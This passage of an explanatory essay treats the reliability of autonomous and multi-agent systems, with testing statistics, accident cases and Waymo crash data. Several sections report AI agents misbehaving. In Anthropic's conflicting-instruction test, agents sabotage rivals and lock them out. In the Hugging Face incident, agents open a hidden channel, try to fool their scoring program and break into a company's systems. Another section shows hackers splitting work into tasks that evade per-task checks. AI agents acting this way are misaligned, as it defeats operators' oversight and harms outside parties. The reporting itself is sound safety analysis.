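| Model | All three runs agreed, no real pattern | All three runs agreed, weak real pattern |
|---|---|---|
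| Opus | 80% | 85% |
| Sol | 85% | 70% |
| Terra | 70% | 70% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45% | 15% |

Each condition had only 20 data sets, so small differences between models mean little, but the gap between Qwen3-32B and the other three is much larger. Across both conditions, two runs on the same data disagreed 12% of the time for Opus, 15% for Sol and 20% for Terra. A user who ran one of these agents only once would see no sign that a second run might contradict the first.

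### Length, demands and capability

The evidence is strongest for the number of demands, because researchers chose how many instructions to give, which let them rule out many other explanations, and a program could check whether each instruction was followed. Models become much less likely to follow every instruction as the list grows, partly because small error rates compound and partly because models follow a smaller share of a long list.

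Some of the best evidence on length comes from long conversations, where researchers can keep the demands the same. Kutomanov describes SEQUOR, a 2026 test in which models had to keep following constraints, such as on style or format, through 50 turns of conversation. From the first turn to the last, accuracy fell by more than 11% with one constraint and by more than 38% with several. This suggests that longer conversations reduce accuracy even when the number of demands doesn't change, and reduce it more when there are several demands. However, another language model judged the answers, and in an earlier experiment by Harada and colleagues, such a judge accepted about 66% of answers when a program accepted only 21%.

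There is no good evidence that capability by itself makes systems less consistent. On hard questions, a greater share of some larger models' errors varied, but those models made fewer errors overall, and Opus, Sol and Terra agreed with themselves far more often than Qwen3-32B did. Capability is more clearly linked to problems caused by goals the operator left out. A robot rewarded only for speed will be slow and mostly harmless if it is weak, but a capable one will find the faster route through the flower beds.

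## When several systems work against each other

Suppose the owner of the city robot buys more robots. Even if they all have the same clear goal, two of them may block each other in a narrow passage. The number of combinations to test also grows quickly with the size of the fleet.

### Pairs and joint actions

A fleet of *n* robots has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, because each robot can pair with *n* − 1 others and halving the total avoids counting each pair twice. If each robot has *k* possible actions, the fleet has *k*ⁿ possible joint actions at each step, which is another form of state-space explosion.

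| Robots | Pairs | Joint actions per step, with four actions each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 16 |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 |
| 10 | 45 | about a million |
| 20 | 190 | about 10¹² |
| 100 | 4,950 | about 10⁶⁰ |

The number of pairs of robots is usually a better guide than the number of robots to how often they will obstruct each other. Suppose any two robots have a 0.1% chance of obstructing each other on a given day. Ten robots form 45 pairs, so at least one obstruction would occur on about 4% of days. A hundred robots form 4,950 pairs, so about five obstructions would occur on an average day, and fewer than 1% of days would pass without one.

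This assumes that every robot is equally likely to meet every other. If each of the 100 robots works in its own district and meets only four neighbours, only 200 pairs ever meet, and the owner can expect one obstruction every five days. Doubling the fleet then doubles the number of obstructions instead of quadrupling it.

### Rules that are correct only on their own

Driving on either side of the road is safe if everyone uses the same side. If ten drivers each chose a side by tossing a coin, the chance that they would all choose the same side is 1 in 512. Each additional driver halves that chance, because the number of possible combinations doubles while only two are safe. A shared rule about which side to use solves the problem for any number of drivers.

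Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, divide the failures of groups of AI systems into three kinds:

- Miscoordination, in which systems with the same goal fail to cooperate.
- Conflict, in which systems with different goals fail to cooperate.
- Collusion, in which systems cooperate although people want them to compete, as when rival shops' pricing programs keep prices high.

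To demonstrate miscoordination, researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to move right for emergency vehicles, following American practice, and another to move left, following Indian practice. In simulated traffic, the two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 trials, compared with two of 40 for models without this training.

Each specialised model's rule worked when the other vehicles had the same training. The researchers deliberately chose rules that clash, so the 77.5% failure rate doesn't show how often such clashes happen in practice. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* predicts that miscoordination will become less of a problem as systems get better at communicating, except where they must decide in a split second or where communicating takes too many resources.

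### The book that cost 23 million dollars

In spring 2011, a researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory went to Amazon to buy *The Making of a Fly*, a classic work on developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91 (Heer, 2011, *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*).

Eisen followed the prices and worked out what the two sellers' programs were doing. Techdirt's *The Infinite Loop Of Algorithmic Pricing On Amazon* quotes his account of the daily cycle:

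- The seller "profnath" set its price at 0.9983 times the price of its rival, "bordeebook".
- Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new price.

Each daily cycle multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.2684, so they rose by about 27% a day and doubled roughly every three days. When profnath's price was $1.73 million, bordeebook's rule set its own at about $2.2 million. Ten more cycles multiplied that by 10.8, bringing bordeebook's copy to its peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April.

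Each rule made some sense by itself. Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook* explains that profnath's program kept its copy slightly cheaper than the competition. Eisen guessed that bordeebook charged more because it had no copy and would have to buy one elsewhere to fill an order.

Prices under two such rules rise without limit if the product of the factors is above 1 and fall towards zero if it is below 1, so neither factor alone determines the direction. If both sellers had used profnath's factor, the product would have been about 0.9966, and the price would have halved about every seven months.

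Somebody at profnath eventually noticed and cut its price to $106.23. Black Gate's *Why Amazon Lists Books For Over $20 Million* reports that bordeebook's program then set its price at $134.97. If both programs had kept following their old rules, bordeebook's price would have passed $23 million again after 51 days. A price ceiling in either program would have prevented that.

Anyone who knew both factors could have predicted the price weeks ahead with a pocket calculator. But the sellers had set up their programs separately, and neither had a reason to do that calculation.

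### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. In an interactively complex system, parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot quickly understand. In a tightly coupled system, a change in one part rapidly affects others, with little slack or time for people to step in.

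| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple interactions** | Post offices | Dams |
| **Complex interactions** | Universities | Nuclear power stations |

Perrow developed the theory from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had been signalled to close, but the operators thought it meant the valve was shut. Another misleading instrument suggested that the reactor had too much water, so the operators reduced the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. Each fault was fairly minor, but the operators could not work out the combination in time.

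Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from how a system is built, not because they are frequent. He also warned that safety devices can make matters worse, because each one can interact with the rest of the system.

The two Amazon programs were loosely coupled, since each changed its price once a day and people had weeks to notice. Share trading can be much more tightly coupled. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. US regulators found that high-speed trading programs had traded more than 27,000 futures contracts in 14 seconds but added only about 200 to their holdings. Prices began to recover after an automatic five-second pause in trading. Economists still disagree about how much of the fall these programs caused.

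The main reply to Perrow came from Berkeley researchers Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, who studied what they called high-reliability organisations. Air traffic control and US aircraft carriers are both complex and tightly coupled, yet they had far fewer serious accidents than Perrow's theory seemed to imply. The researchers credited constant training, overlapping checks, and a habit of reporting small mistakes before they grew.

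The carriers also combined central control with local freedom to improvise, although one of Perrow's strongest arguments was that no organisation could have both. He thought that tight coupling requires central control, so that people respond quickly and in the same way, while complexity requires local staff who are free to improvise. In routine work on the carriers, officers gave orders through a strict hierarchy. Authority passed to whoever had the relevant expertise when the pace rose, and even a junior sailor could stop a landing.

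The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of close calls with American nuclear weapons. He found more support for Perrow, although none of those close calls led to an accidental nuclear war. The dispute is hard to settle partly because neither side quantifies how complex or how tightly coupled a system is. The theories are also partly compatible, because an accident can be impossible to rule out and still be very rare. By 2014, airlines had about one fatal accident per five million departures, a fifth of the rate in the 1980s, even though aircraft had become more complex.

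The Berkeley researchers' findings apply less directly to a fleet of robots. The organisations they studied depended on experienced people who noticed when something was odd and had time to speak up. An owner whose robots interact faster than her staff can follow would have to build similar checks into the robots or slow them down.

### Wikipedia's bots

Wikipedia has unusually complete records of programs undoing each other's work. These programs, called bots, repair links, correct spelling and remove vandalism, usually without a person approving each edit. *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova et al., 2016) counted reverts in 13 language editions over roughly Wikipedia's first ten years. A revert restores an earlier version of a page, undoing someone else's changes.

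Over that period, a bot reverted other bots an average of 105 times on the English Wikipedia, 24 times on the German edition and 185 times on the Portuguese one. Human editors reverted one another about three times on average. The researchers concluded that bots built to help often undo each other's edits pointlessly, sometimes for years.

These averages overstate how prone bots were to conflict, because a busy bot makes far more edits than a typical person. The study found that reverts made up a smaller share of bots' edits than of people's. A total of 105 reverts over ten years is also less than one a month.

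Geiger and Halfaker, in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (2018), repeated the analysis with newer data and checked what the bots had been doing. They concluded that the overwhelming majority of these reverts were routine maintenance. For example, Addbot reverted 146,614 contributions by other bots. These were links between different language versions of an article, and the copies on each page were no longer needed because Wikipedia had begun to keep the links in a central database. Addbot's operator had asked the group that approves bots for permission to remove them.

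Addbot did this work in 2013, after the period that Tsvetkova and colleagues studied, so it cannot account for their figures. But bots did similar maintenance earlier. If an editor renames an article, a bot updates the pages that redirect readers to it. If somebody later restores the old name, another bot changes the redirects back. The records then show one bot reverting another, although both correctly followed people's decisions.

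The number of reverts alone cannot distinguish such cases from a real conflict. Suppose one bot reverts another once on each of 100 pages, and the other never responds. Two other bots take turns reverting each other on a single page, 50 times each. Both cases add 100 reverts to the total, but only the second looks like a conflict.

The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that separately written bots sometimes undo each other's work, but not the claim that Wikipedia's bots were mostly fighting. Halfaker worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, so he had some interest in a favourable conclusion, but the edit histories and approval requests are public and other researchers can check them.

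### More agents on one project

AI agents can negotiate and divide up work in ways that Wikipedia's bots could not. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of 10 to 80 agents each spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual computer, and each group shared a forum and a code repository. Anthropic tested five of its models and measured how many of the agents' proposed changes made it into the shared program.

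That share fell as the groups grew, steeply for the two oldest models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. In groups of 80, agents running these models proposed 876 and 980 changes respectively, or about 11 and 12 per agent. Most of the changes never entered the program, often because they conflicted and the agents abandoned them. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference.

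Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Claude Sonnet 5 had a high acceptance rate while also doing a good deal of shared work. All the groups produced bad games, so the acceptance rate measures how well agents avoided clashes but is a poor measure of whether they achieved anything useful.

Larger groups do better when the work divides easily. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 45 cooperating agents found 266 security flaws in software, while agents working separately found 21. The cooperating agents used about four times as much computation, and about half of the flaws they found were in places where the separate agents had not been told to look. After allowing for both differences, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable.

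Kim and Liu (2026), in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, tested 180 arrangements of agents at Google and found a similar division. Coordination greatly improved results on tasks whose parts can be done at the same time, but worsened them on tasks whose steps must be done in order. Their statistical model identified the best arrangement for 87% of tasks that were not used to build it. The type of task therefore predicts the effect of adding agents fairly well, at least in tests like theirs.

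Agents can also make worse decisions when information is split among them. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice, such as which candidate to hire. The facts all four shared favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had facts of its own that together pointed to the right one. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right, while groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups running other models 17% to 36%.

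### Incompatible instructions

Anthropic also tested what happens when agents' instructions conflict. It told three copies of the same model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language, and did not tell them about one another. Each instruction was reasonable, but the program could end up in only one language.

With every model tested, the agents soon treated one another's work as deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage it. They shut down one another's programs, disguised their own, and in many runs locked the other agents out of the computer. Each agent consistently pursued its own instruction, so this was a different problem from incoherence in a single system.

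Anthropic ran the test 120 times with each model, and how the runs ended depended heavily on the model. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, whereas most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. The more capable Mythos models often locked out their rivals before making peace.

In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a speed contest between the three languages, and the losing agents accepted the result and gave up their tasks. An agreement like this stops the damage, but two of the three users still don't get the program they asked for. In other runs, the agents explained the conflict and asked a person to settle it, which at least gives the users a say.

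### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents from several OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents in the test had discovered a way to exchange messages. Those 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

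Many of the agents had impossible tasks because of mistakes in the test. They looked for ways to fool the program that scored their work, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. This failure most resembles what Hammond and colleagues call collusion, since the agents cooperated when their operator had wanted them to work alone.

A group of 1,200 agents contains 719,400 pairs, but the agents didn't have to find one another pair by pair because they shared a message board. They also developed rules that let an agent claim a piece of work, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, so watching whether each agent was pursuing its own score would not have been enough to predict its behavior.

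Cooperation sometimes broke down. One agent announced a plan and gave the others only about 40 seconds to object. Another accidentally impersonated a fellow agent and triggered an action nobody wanted. METR could not determine how much the coordination helped overall. The agents never found a general way to fool the scoring program during the period METR studied.

Among agents that had been using the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. That figure does not apply to agents in general. Anderson notes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had also switched off some monitoring and used models that were less inclined to refuse hacking tasks. METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the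 records, though they describe those agents as often unreliable.

Anderson concludes more broadly that a group of agents may be unsafe even if each agent is safe. In a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, hackers used Claude to split the work into harmless-looking tasks and passed these to separate copies of the model. A check on any one task could easily have missed the campaign.

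### People and machines correcting each other

A person and a machine can also work against each other when both try to correct the same problem. Suppose a robot has drifted a metre to the left of its path. Its software and a remote supervisor each steer it a metre to the right at the same moment, so it ends up a metre too far to the right. If both keep responding this way, the robot will swing from side to side indefinitely, although either alone would have corrected it in one step.

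As with the Amazon sellers, the result depends on how the controllers' rules combine. If *n* controllers each correct a fraction *f* of the error at the same time, the error is multiplied by 1 − *nf* at every step, so it shrinks only if *nf* is between 0 and 2. Two controllers that each correct half of the error remove it in one step. Three that each correct all of it double its size at every step.

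The crash of a China Airlines Airbus at Nagoya, Japan, on 26 April 1994 involved a conflict of this kind. As the aircraft came in to land, the co-pilot accidentally switched on a mode meant for abandoning a landing. The crew pushed the nose down to continue their approach, while the autopilot adjusted the tail to raise it. When the captain gave up the landing, the aircraft climbed too steeply, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people. Either landing or climbing away could have been safe, but the crew was trying to land while the autopilot was set to climb.

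Sparrow and colleagues anticipate the same problem in military teams. A person and a machine may fail because they follow different plans, even though either plan would have worked. Investigators then cannot attribute the failure to either one alone, and testing them separately would not have revealed it.

The opposite problem arises when a person and an autonomous system each leave a task to the other. Sparrow and colleagues discuss two Tesla cars that ran into stationary fire engines while partly driving themselves. They thought the cars' software probably ignored radar signals from stationary objects, to avoid constant false alarms, and relied on the driver to watch for such objects. The drivers were distracted. This explanation was provisional because official investigations were still under way when they wrote.

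More explanation from the machine can help, but only up to a point. Sparrow and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment with RoboLeader, a program that advised people guiding a convoy of robotic vehicles. Teams did best when the program recommended a route change and gave a reason, such as dense fog. They did worse when it gave no reason, and also when it showed the age of its information along with the reason, because people then had too much to take in and relied on the program too readily.

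### When identical systems fail together

Machines that share a design can avoid clashing rules, for example by all keeping to the same side. But as Sparrow and colleagues warned, they may also all fail at once.

Suppose each of a city's 1,000 delivery robots stops working on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, about ten robots will be out of action on a typical day, and the owner can keep a few spares. If all the failures come from one shared fault, the whole fleet will work on 99 days out of 100 and stop on the other, which could leave the city without deliveries that day. Each robot is equally reliable in both cases.

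Even a small overlap in the causes of failure makes a backup less useful. If two systems each fail on 1% of days and their failures are independent, both will fail on the same day about once in 27 years. If a tenth of each system's failures come from a fault they share, this will happen about once in two and a half years.

Anthropic found that copies of one model often make the same choice even when they have many options. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name. In another test, agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with requests, and in one run it received 2.4 million and accepted only 117. A single agent sending frequent requests might have done little harm.

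Anthropic acknowledges that agents' choices should vary more outside the laboratory, where their backgrounds and instructions differ. Anderson recommends monitoring a group of agents with a model from a different family, which is less likely to share their faults. One advantage of a shared fault is that engineers who find it in one machine can correct it in all of them.

### Unpredictable members of a reliable group

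Adding machines can also make the overall result more predictable. Two identical robots that meet in a narrow passage may keep backing up together if both follow the same fixed rule. If each instead chooses at random whether to wait or back up, exactly one will make way on half of the attempts on average, and the chance that this happens within five attempts is about 97%. The dispatcher can no longer predict which robot will back up, but she can be much more confident that both will get through.

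Daniel Trusilo, a researcher at the University of St. Gallen, describes a similar effect in his Lieber Institute article on drone swarms. He attributes it to emergent behaviour, which arises from interactions between a swarm's members and is hard to predict from any one of them. He compares it to an ant colony, where thousands of ants build complex tunnels together.

Simple redundancy can also make a swarm more reliable than its members. Suppose a mission needs at least 10 of its 20 drones to work, and each has an 80% chance of working. If they fail independently, the chance that enough will work is above 99.9%, although nobody can tell beforehand which ones will fail. But if there is also a 5% chance that a shared fault disables them all, the chance of having enough working drones falls to about 95%, and adding more drones of the same design will hardly improve it.

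Trusilo adds that opponents and supporters of swarms can both be right, because opponents assess each drone while supporters assess the whole swarm.

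## How much testing can establish

An owner who knows how often failures happen can plan for them, for example by keeping spare robots. She can estimate that rate by testing, but the failures that worry her most are usually rare, so a short test will probably contain none of them.

### The rule of three

Suppose the city robot completes 300 test trips without a failure. Its failure rate may still be above zero. A robot that fails on 0.1% of trips would complete 300 without a failure about 74% of the time. A failure rate of 5% is much harder to believe, because a robot with that rate would complete a 300-trip test without a failure only about once in five million tests.

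Statisticians often rule out any rate that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest remaining rate is easy to calculate:

- If the robot has a chance *p* of failing on each trip, and trips are independent, its chance of *n* clean trips is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.
- Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3.
- When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

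If a robot completes *n* trips without failing, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. The bound is about 1% after 300 such trips and about 0.1% after 3,000. If the robot fails once in *n* trips, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*.

The 5% threshold is a convention. For 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, and for 50% confidence it becomes 0.7. The confidence level describes the test, not the particular robot. A robot with a failure rate above the bound would pass less than 5% of the time, but if an owner tests only such robots, all those that pass will still have failure rates above the bound.

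### Deaths on the road and failures in flight

In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. In 2013, US traffic crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars kill people no more often than that, a company would have to drive them about 275 million miles (3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸)) without a death. This would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph.

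The requirement is lowest if no one dies during testing. With one death, it would rise to about 435 million miles. To estimate a fatality rate of this size to within 20%, the company would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles and about 400 years. Safer cars' crash rates are harder to measure because there are fewer crashes to count. Injury rates are much easier to test. People report about 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars match that rate.

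Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not prove a car safe before its release. At the time, Google had 55 test cars, which had driven 1.3 million miles in six years. Waymo, which grew out of that project, now adds about 50 million miles in three months, so its fleet could cover the required 275 million miles in about 16 months. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a US rate of 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles for 2022, which would lower the requirement to about 224 million miles. But Waymo can drive this far only because it has already released its cars to the public.

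Aviation sets a far stricter standard. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered software that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions, or once every 10¹⁰ hours on average. Testers could expect to wait 1.1 million years for the first failure with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Per hour of operation, this standard is about 2,700 times as strict as the fatality rate of human drivers at 25 mph.

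As engineers repair the bugs they find in a program, the remaining ones are rarer and take longer to find. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, used data from an earlier experiment to try to predict a program's final reliability from its rate of improvement. As testers removed bugs from one program, its chance of failing on each input fell from 98% to under 0.1%. If this trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aviation standard, and the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

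Adding a backup program doesn't solve the problem either. Two programs could together meet the standard if each were moderately reliable and they failed independently, but Butler and Finelli argue that nobody can verify independence at such low failure rates.

Testing can still establish high reliability in some cases. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with one input a day could meet the standard in about 16 months of testing if a computer could run ten tests a second. Ashmore's *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* describes the levels of reliability that can be scientifically justified as "relatively modest". Testing can easily show that a delivery robot loses no more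 than one parcel in a thousand, but it can't establish the much higher reliability required of an airliner's flight controls.

### A separate test for every condition

A robot with a good overall record may still fail often in particular conditions. The owner could guard against this by testing each combination of conditions separately. Suppose she divides each of the five dimensions of operation into ten levels, such as ten lengths of run and ten kinds of neighbourhood. This gives 10⁵, or 100,000, combinations. By the rule of three, she needs 300 trips without a failure in each combination to show a failure rate below 1%, or 30 million trips in total. If each trip takes half an hour, 100 robots working day and night would need about 17 years.

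A 1% bound is also weak for a machine that crosses roads. To show a failure rate below 0.01% in every cell, she would need three billion trips. If the robot's true failure rate were 1% everywhere, about 5,000 of the 100,000 cells would still produce 300 clean trips by luck. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1% in all the cells at once, she would need about 1,440 clean trips in each, or 144 million in total.

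She can avoid most of this work if trips in one cell are evidence about another. If the robot were equally likely to fail in every cell, 300 trips without a failure, in any mix of cells, would establish the 1% bound for all of them. But she set out to learn whether the robot performs equally well in all conditions, and pooling the trips assumes that it does.

A weaker kind of pooling doesn't need that assumption. If she picks 300 trips at random from the robot's real work and the robot fails on none of them, she can bound its average failure rate at 1%, however much the cells differ. She still learns little about any one cell. Suppose the robot always fails in sleet, and sleet affects one trip in 200. Sleet then adds only 0.5% to the average failure rate, and there is a 22% chance that 300 random trips will include no sleet.

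Knowledge of how the machine works can replace some trials. The owner can reasonably pool results across cells when that knowledge gives her reason to think the cells are alike. The colour of a parcel can't affect the robot's driving if no sensor detects it, so she can combine trips with red and blue parcels. If heavier loads always lengthen the braking distance, a test with the heaviest load also covers the lighter ones. Most faults in ordinary software need only a few conditions to coincide, which can justify testing far fewer combinations, though that may not hold for learned software.

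### When the sample differs from real use

As Sparrow and colleagues warned, testers are unlikely to know how often each situation will arise in use. If the mix of situations in testing differs from the mix in use, even a million test trips may be a poor guide to the next thousand trips.

If no situation is more than ten times as common in use as in testing, the failure rate in use can be at most ten times the rate in testing. For example, 3,000 test trips without a failure, which bound the rate in testing at 0.1%, would bound the rate in use at 1%. But if a situation never arose in testing, no number of test trips limits how often the robot will fail in it.

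Tests may also be easier than real use. The safety researcher David Woods calls this problem "Doyle's catch", after the control engineer John Doyle. Tools for simulation and rapid prototyping are now so good that engineers can demonstrate almost anything under ideal enough conditions, but it is hard to make the system robust enough to work without those conditions.

A delivery robot might be tested in a simulated city with accurate maps, dry pavements and pedestrians who always step aside. A successful run shows that the robot can deliver a parcel in such a city, but not what it will do when the map is out of date and a pedestrian stands still. Repeating the simulation doesn't help. If wet leaves cause a failure on one real trip in 1,000 and the simulator leaves them out, the robot could complete a billion simulated trips and still fail that often outdoors.

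Sparrow and colleagues recommend an "assurance argument", which combines every available kind of evidence instead of relying on trials alone. The US military already does this for equipment that contains explosives, which it accepts after analyses put the chance of a catastrophic failure below one in a million or one in ten million. Establishing such a low chance by testing would be impractical. The strength of an assurance argument depends on the quality of its parts, and several kinds of evidence can reveal things that ordinary trials would miss.

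### Searching simulations for failures

A tester may find failures sooner by using the results of earlier tests to choose the next ones. Suppose the robot fails in ten of the 100,000 cells. Random testing would take about 10,000 tests on average to find one of them. If the simulator also measures how close the robot came to a collision, a search program can vary one dimension at a time and keep whichever level produced the nearest miss. One round takes 50 tests, ten for each of the five dimensions, and a few rounds may lead to a collision.

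This works when danger increases gradually. It is much less useful for a fault like the F-22's, because a flight that stops just short of the date line shows no sign of the fault.

A search also produces far more failures than real use would, so testers have to correct for this before they estimate a failure rate. If they make sleet 100 times as common as in real use, each failure in sleet should count as a hundredth of a failure. They can make that correction only if they know how common sleet will be, so the objection about unknown situations also applies here. They can still repair the faults they have found without knowing this.

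*TeraSim* (2025) describes a simulator built both to expose unknown dangers and to estimate crash rates. Its developers tested the planning software of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, in about 6,000 simulated episodes. The simulated car crashed about once every 240 miles (0.00416 crashes per mile), which the developers put at about 2,000 times the rate of an average human driver. The planner had perfect information about traffic lights and surrounding objects, so a complete car with real sensors might do worse, but unrealistic simulated traffic could have inflated the figure. Either way, 936 hours of simulation were enough to show that the software wasn't ready for the road.

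Sparrow and colleagues consider efficient searching one key to testing autonomous systems, but warn that it may not be enough. Testers who find nothing may have searched in the wrong places.

### Proving chosen properties

A formal proof can cover every situation that satisfies its assumptions, including situations nobody has tried. For example, a proof might assume that a robot travels at no more than 1.5 metres a second, starts braking within 0.2 seconds of detecting an obstacle, and slows by at least 1.5 metres a second every second.

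- Before it brakes, it travels at most 1.5 × 0.2, or 0.3, metres.
- While braking, it travels at most 1.5²/(2 × 1.5), or 0.75, metres.
- It therefore stops within 1.05 metres.

If the robot's sensor detects every stationary obstacle from at least 1.05 metres away, the robot cannot drive into one, whatever route it takes and however long it runs. Engineers still have to establish that the assumptions about the brakes and sensor hold. On ice, the brakes might slow the robot by only 0.5 metres per second each second, and it would need 2.55 metres to stop. The sensor might also miss a glass door.

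Engineers can sometimes prove an assumption too. The 0.2-second limit depends on the worst-case time the robot's computer takes to run the braking program. Kästner (2015), in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, argues that engineers should choose a processor for which they can prove a limit on running time, rather than statistically estimate the timing of an unpredictable one. He says this is possible even for complex single-core processors, though not for every design. He works for AbsInt, which sells software for this kind of analysis.

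A proof applies only to the property that somebody has stated, and "drives considerately" is harder to state precisely than "stops within 1.05 metres". A robot with a proven braking distance could still block a doorway for hours.

### Inspecting decisions

A robot can pass a test for the wrong reason. If it stops for a pedestrian because it has misclassified her as a lamp post, a tester who watches only its movements will record a success. The error may become dangerous when she starts to walk, because the robot predicts that a lamp post will stay still.

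Sparrow and colleagues therefore want testers to record what the machine perceived, how it interpreted the situation and why it selected an action. These records would help testers tell a faulty sensor from poor reasoning, or a bad algorithm from bad training data, and so find out what to repair. The NTSB's reconstruction of the Uber crash depended on such records.

Internal records can also supply more evidence per mile. If a robot wrongly changes an object's label 1,000 times for every collision, engineers can measure whether an update has reduced these errors long before they can measure whether it has reduced collisions. They would still need to check that fewer of these errors lead to fewer collisions.

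In 2018, Sparrow and colleagues considered much of this an open research problem. Engineers didn't have a good description of what sound reasoning looks like inside such a machine, and these machines have limited space, weight and power to spare for recording equipment.

### Expanding in stages

An owner who can't rule out rare failures in advance can start with a small service and expand it as evidence accumulates. Under the rule of three, the failure rate after *n* clean trips may still be as high as 3/*n*, so the next *m* trips could bring up to 3*m*/*n* failures on average. After 1,000 clean trips, that is up to three failures in the next 1,000 trips, or 30 in the next 10,000. A longer clean record doesn't by itself lower the total for a tenfold expansion, because the number of new trips grows as fast as the bound on the failure rate shrinks.

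Waymo has expanded in stages, some of them large. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) reports that Waymo's annual driverless mileage in Phoenix grew from 74,000 in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024, and in Los Angeles from 140,000 to 5 million in a single year.

The early stages expose the public to a machine whose safety is still uncertain. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) points out that cars released early might improve faster and save more lives overall, but a bad crash could cause a backlash that stops the industry. Something like this happened to the driverless-taxi company Cruise, which stopped running cars without drivers in October 2023 after one of them dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path.

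### Waymo's safety record

Waymo's taxis provide the strongest evidence that a complex autonomous system can become statistically predictable within a limited service. Waymo reports that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. They had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, regardless of fault.

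Waymo compares its taxis with people driving passenger vehicles in the same counties, on streets other than motorways. It starts from crashes reported to the police and gives more weight to the areas where its taxis drive most. It also adjusts for the estimated 32% of human injury crashes that nobody reports. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 73%.

Waymo published the following injury-crash rates by area for driving through March 2026.

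| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 80.6 | 0.57 | 2.03 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 67.1 | 0.70 | 7.25 |
| Los Angeles | 51.8 | 0.91 | 2.42 |
| Austin | 15.8 | 0.70 | 3.35 |
| Atlanta | 5.4 | 0.93 | 6.60 |

Waymo's injury crash rate in its worst area is 1.6 times the rate in its best, compared with 3.6 times for human drivers. From Waymo's overall rate to March alone, 0.71 per million miles, one could have forecast about 36 injury crashes over the next 50.7 million miles, with a range of about 24 to 48 to allow for chance. Waymo's rounded totals for June imply that there were between 22 and 35. The forecast would have been roughly right, if a little high, but nobody could have predicted where or when any of those crashes would happen.

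The reduction in crashes also varies by type. At human rates, Waymo's cars would have had 340 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions by March, but they had 13. They had 6 with pedestrians instead of 81. The reduction was smallest for rear-end crashes, with 73 instead of 139. Because the other types fell further below human rates, rear-end crashes made up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about 16% for human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) relies on this relationship between rates and shares to compare the mix of crashes without knowing how far each company's cars have driven.

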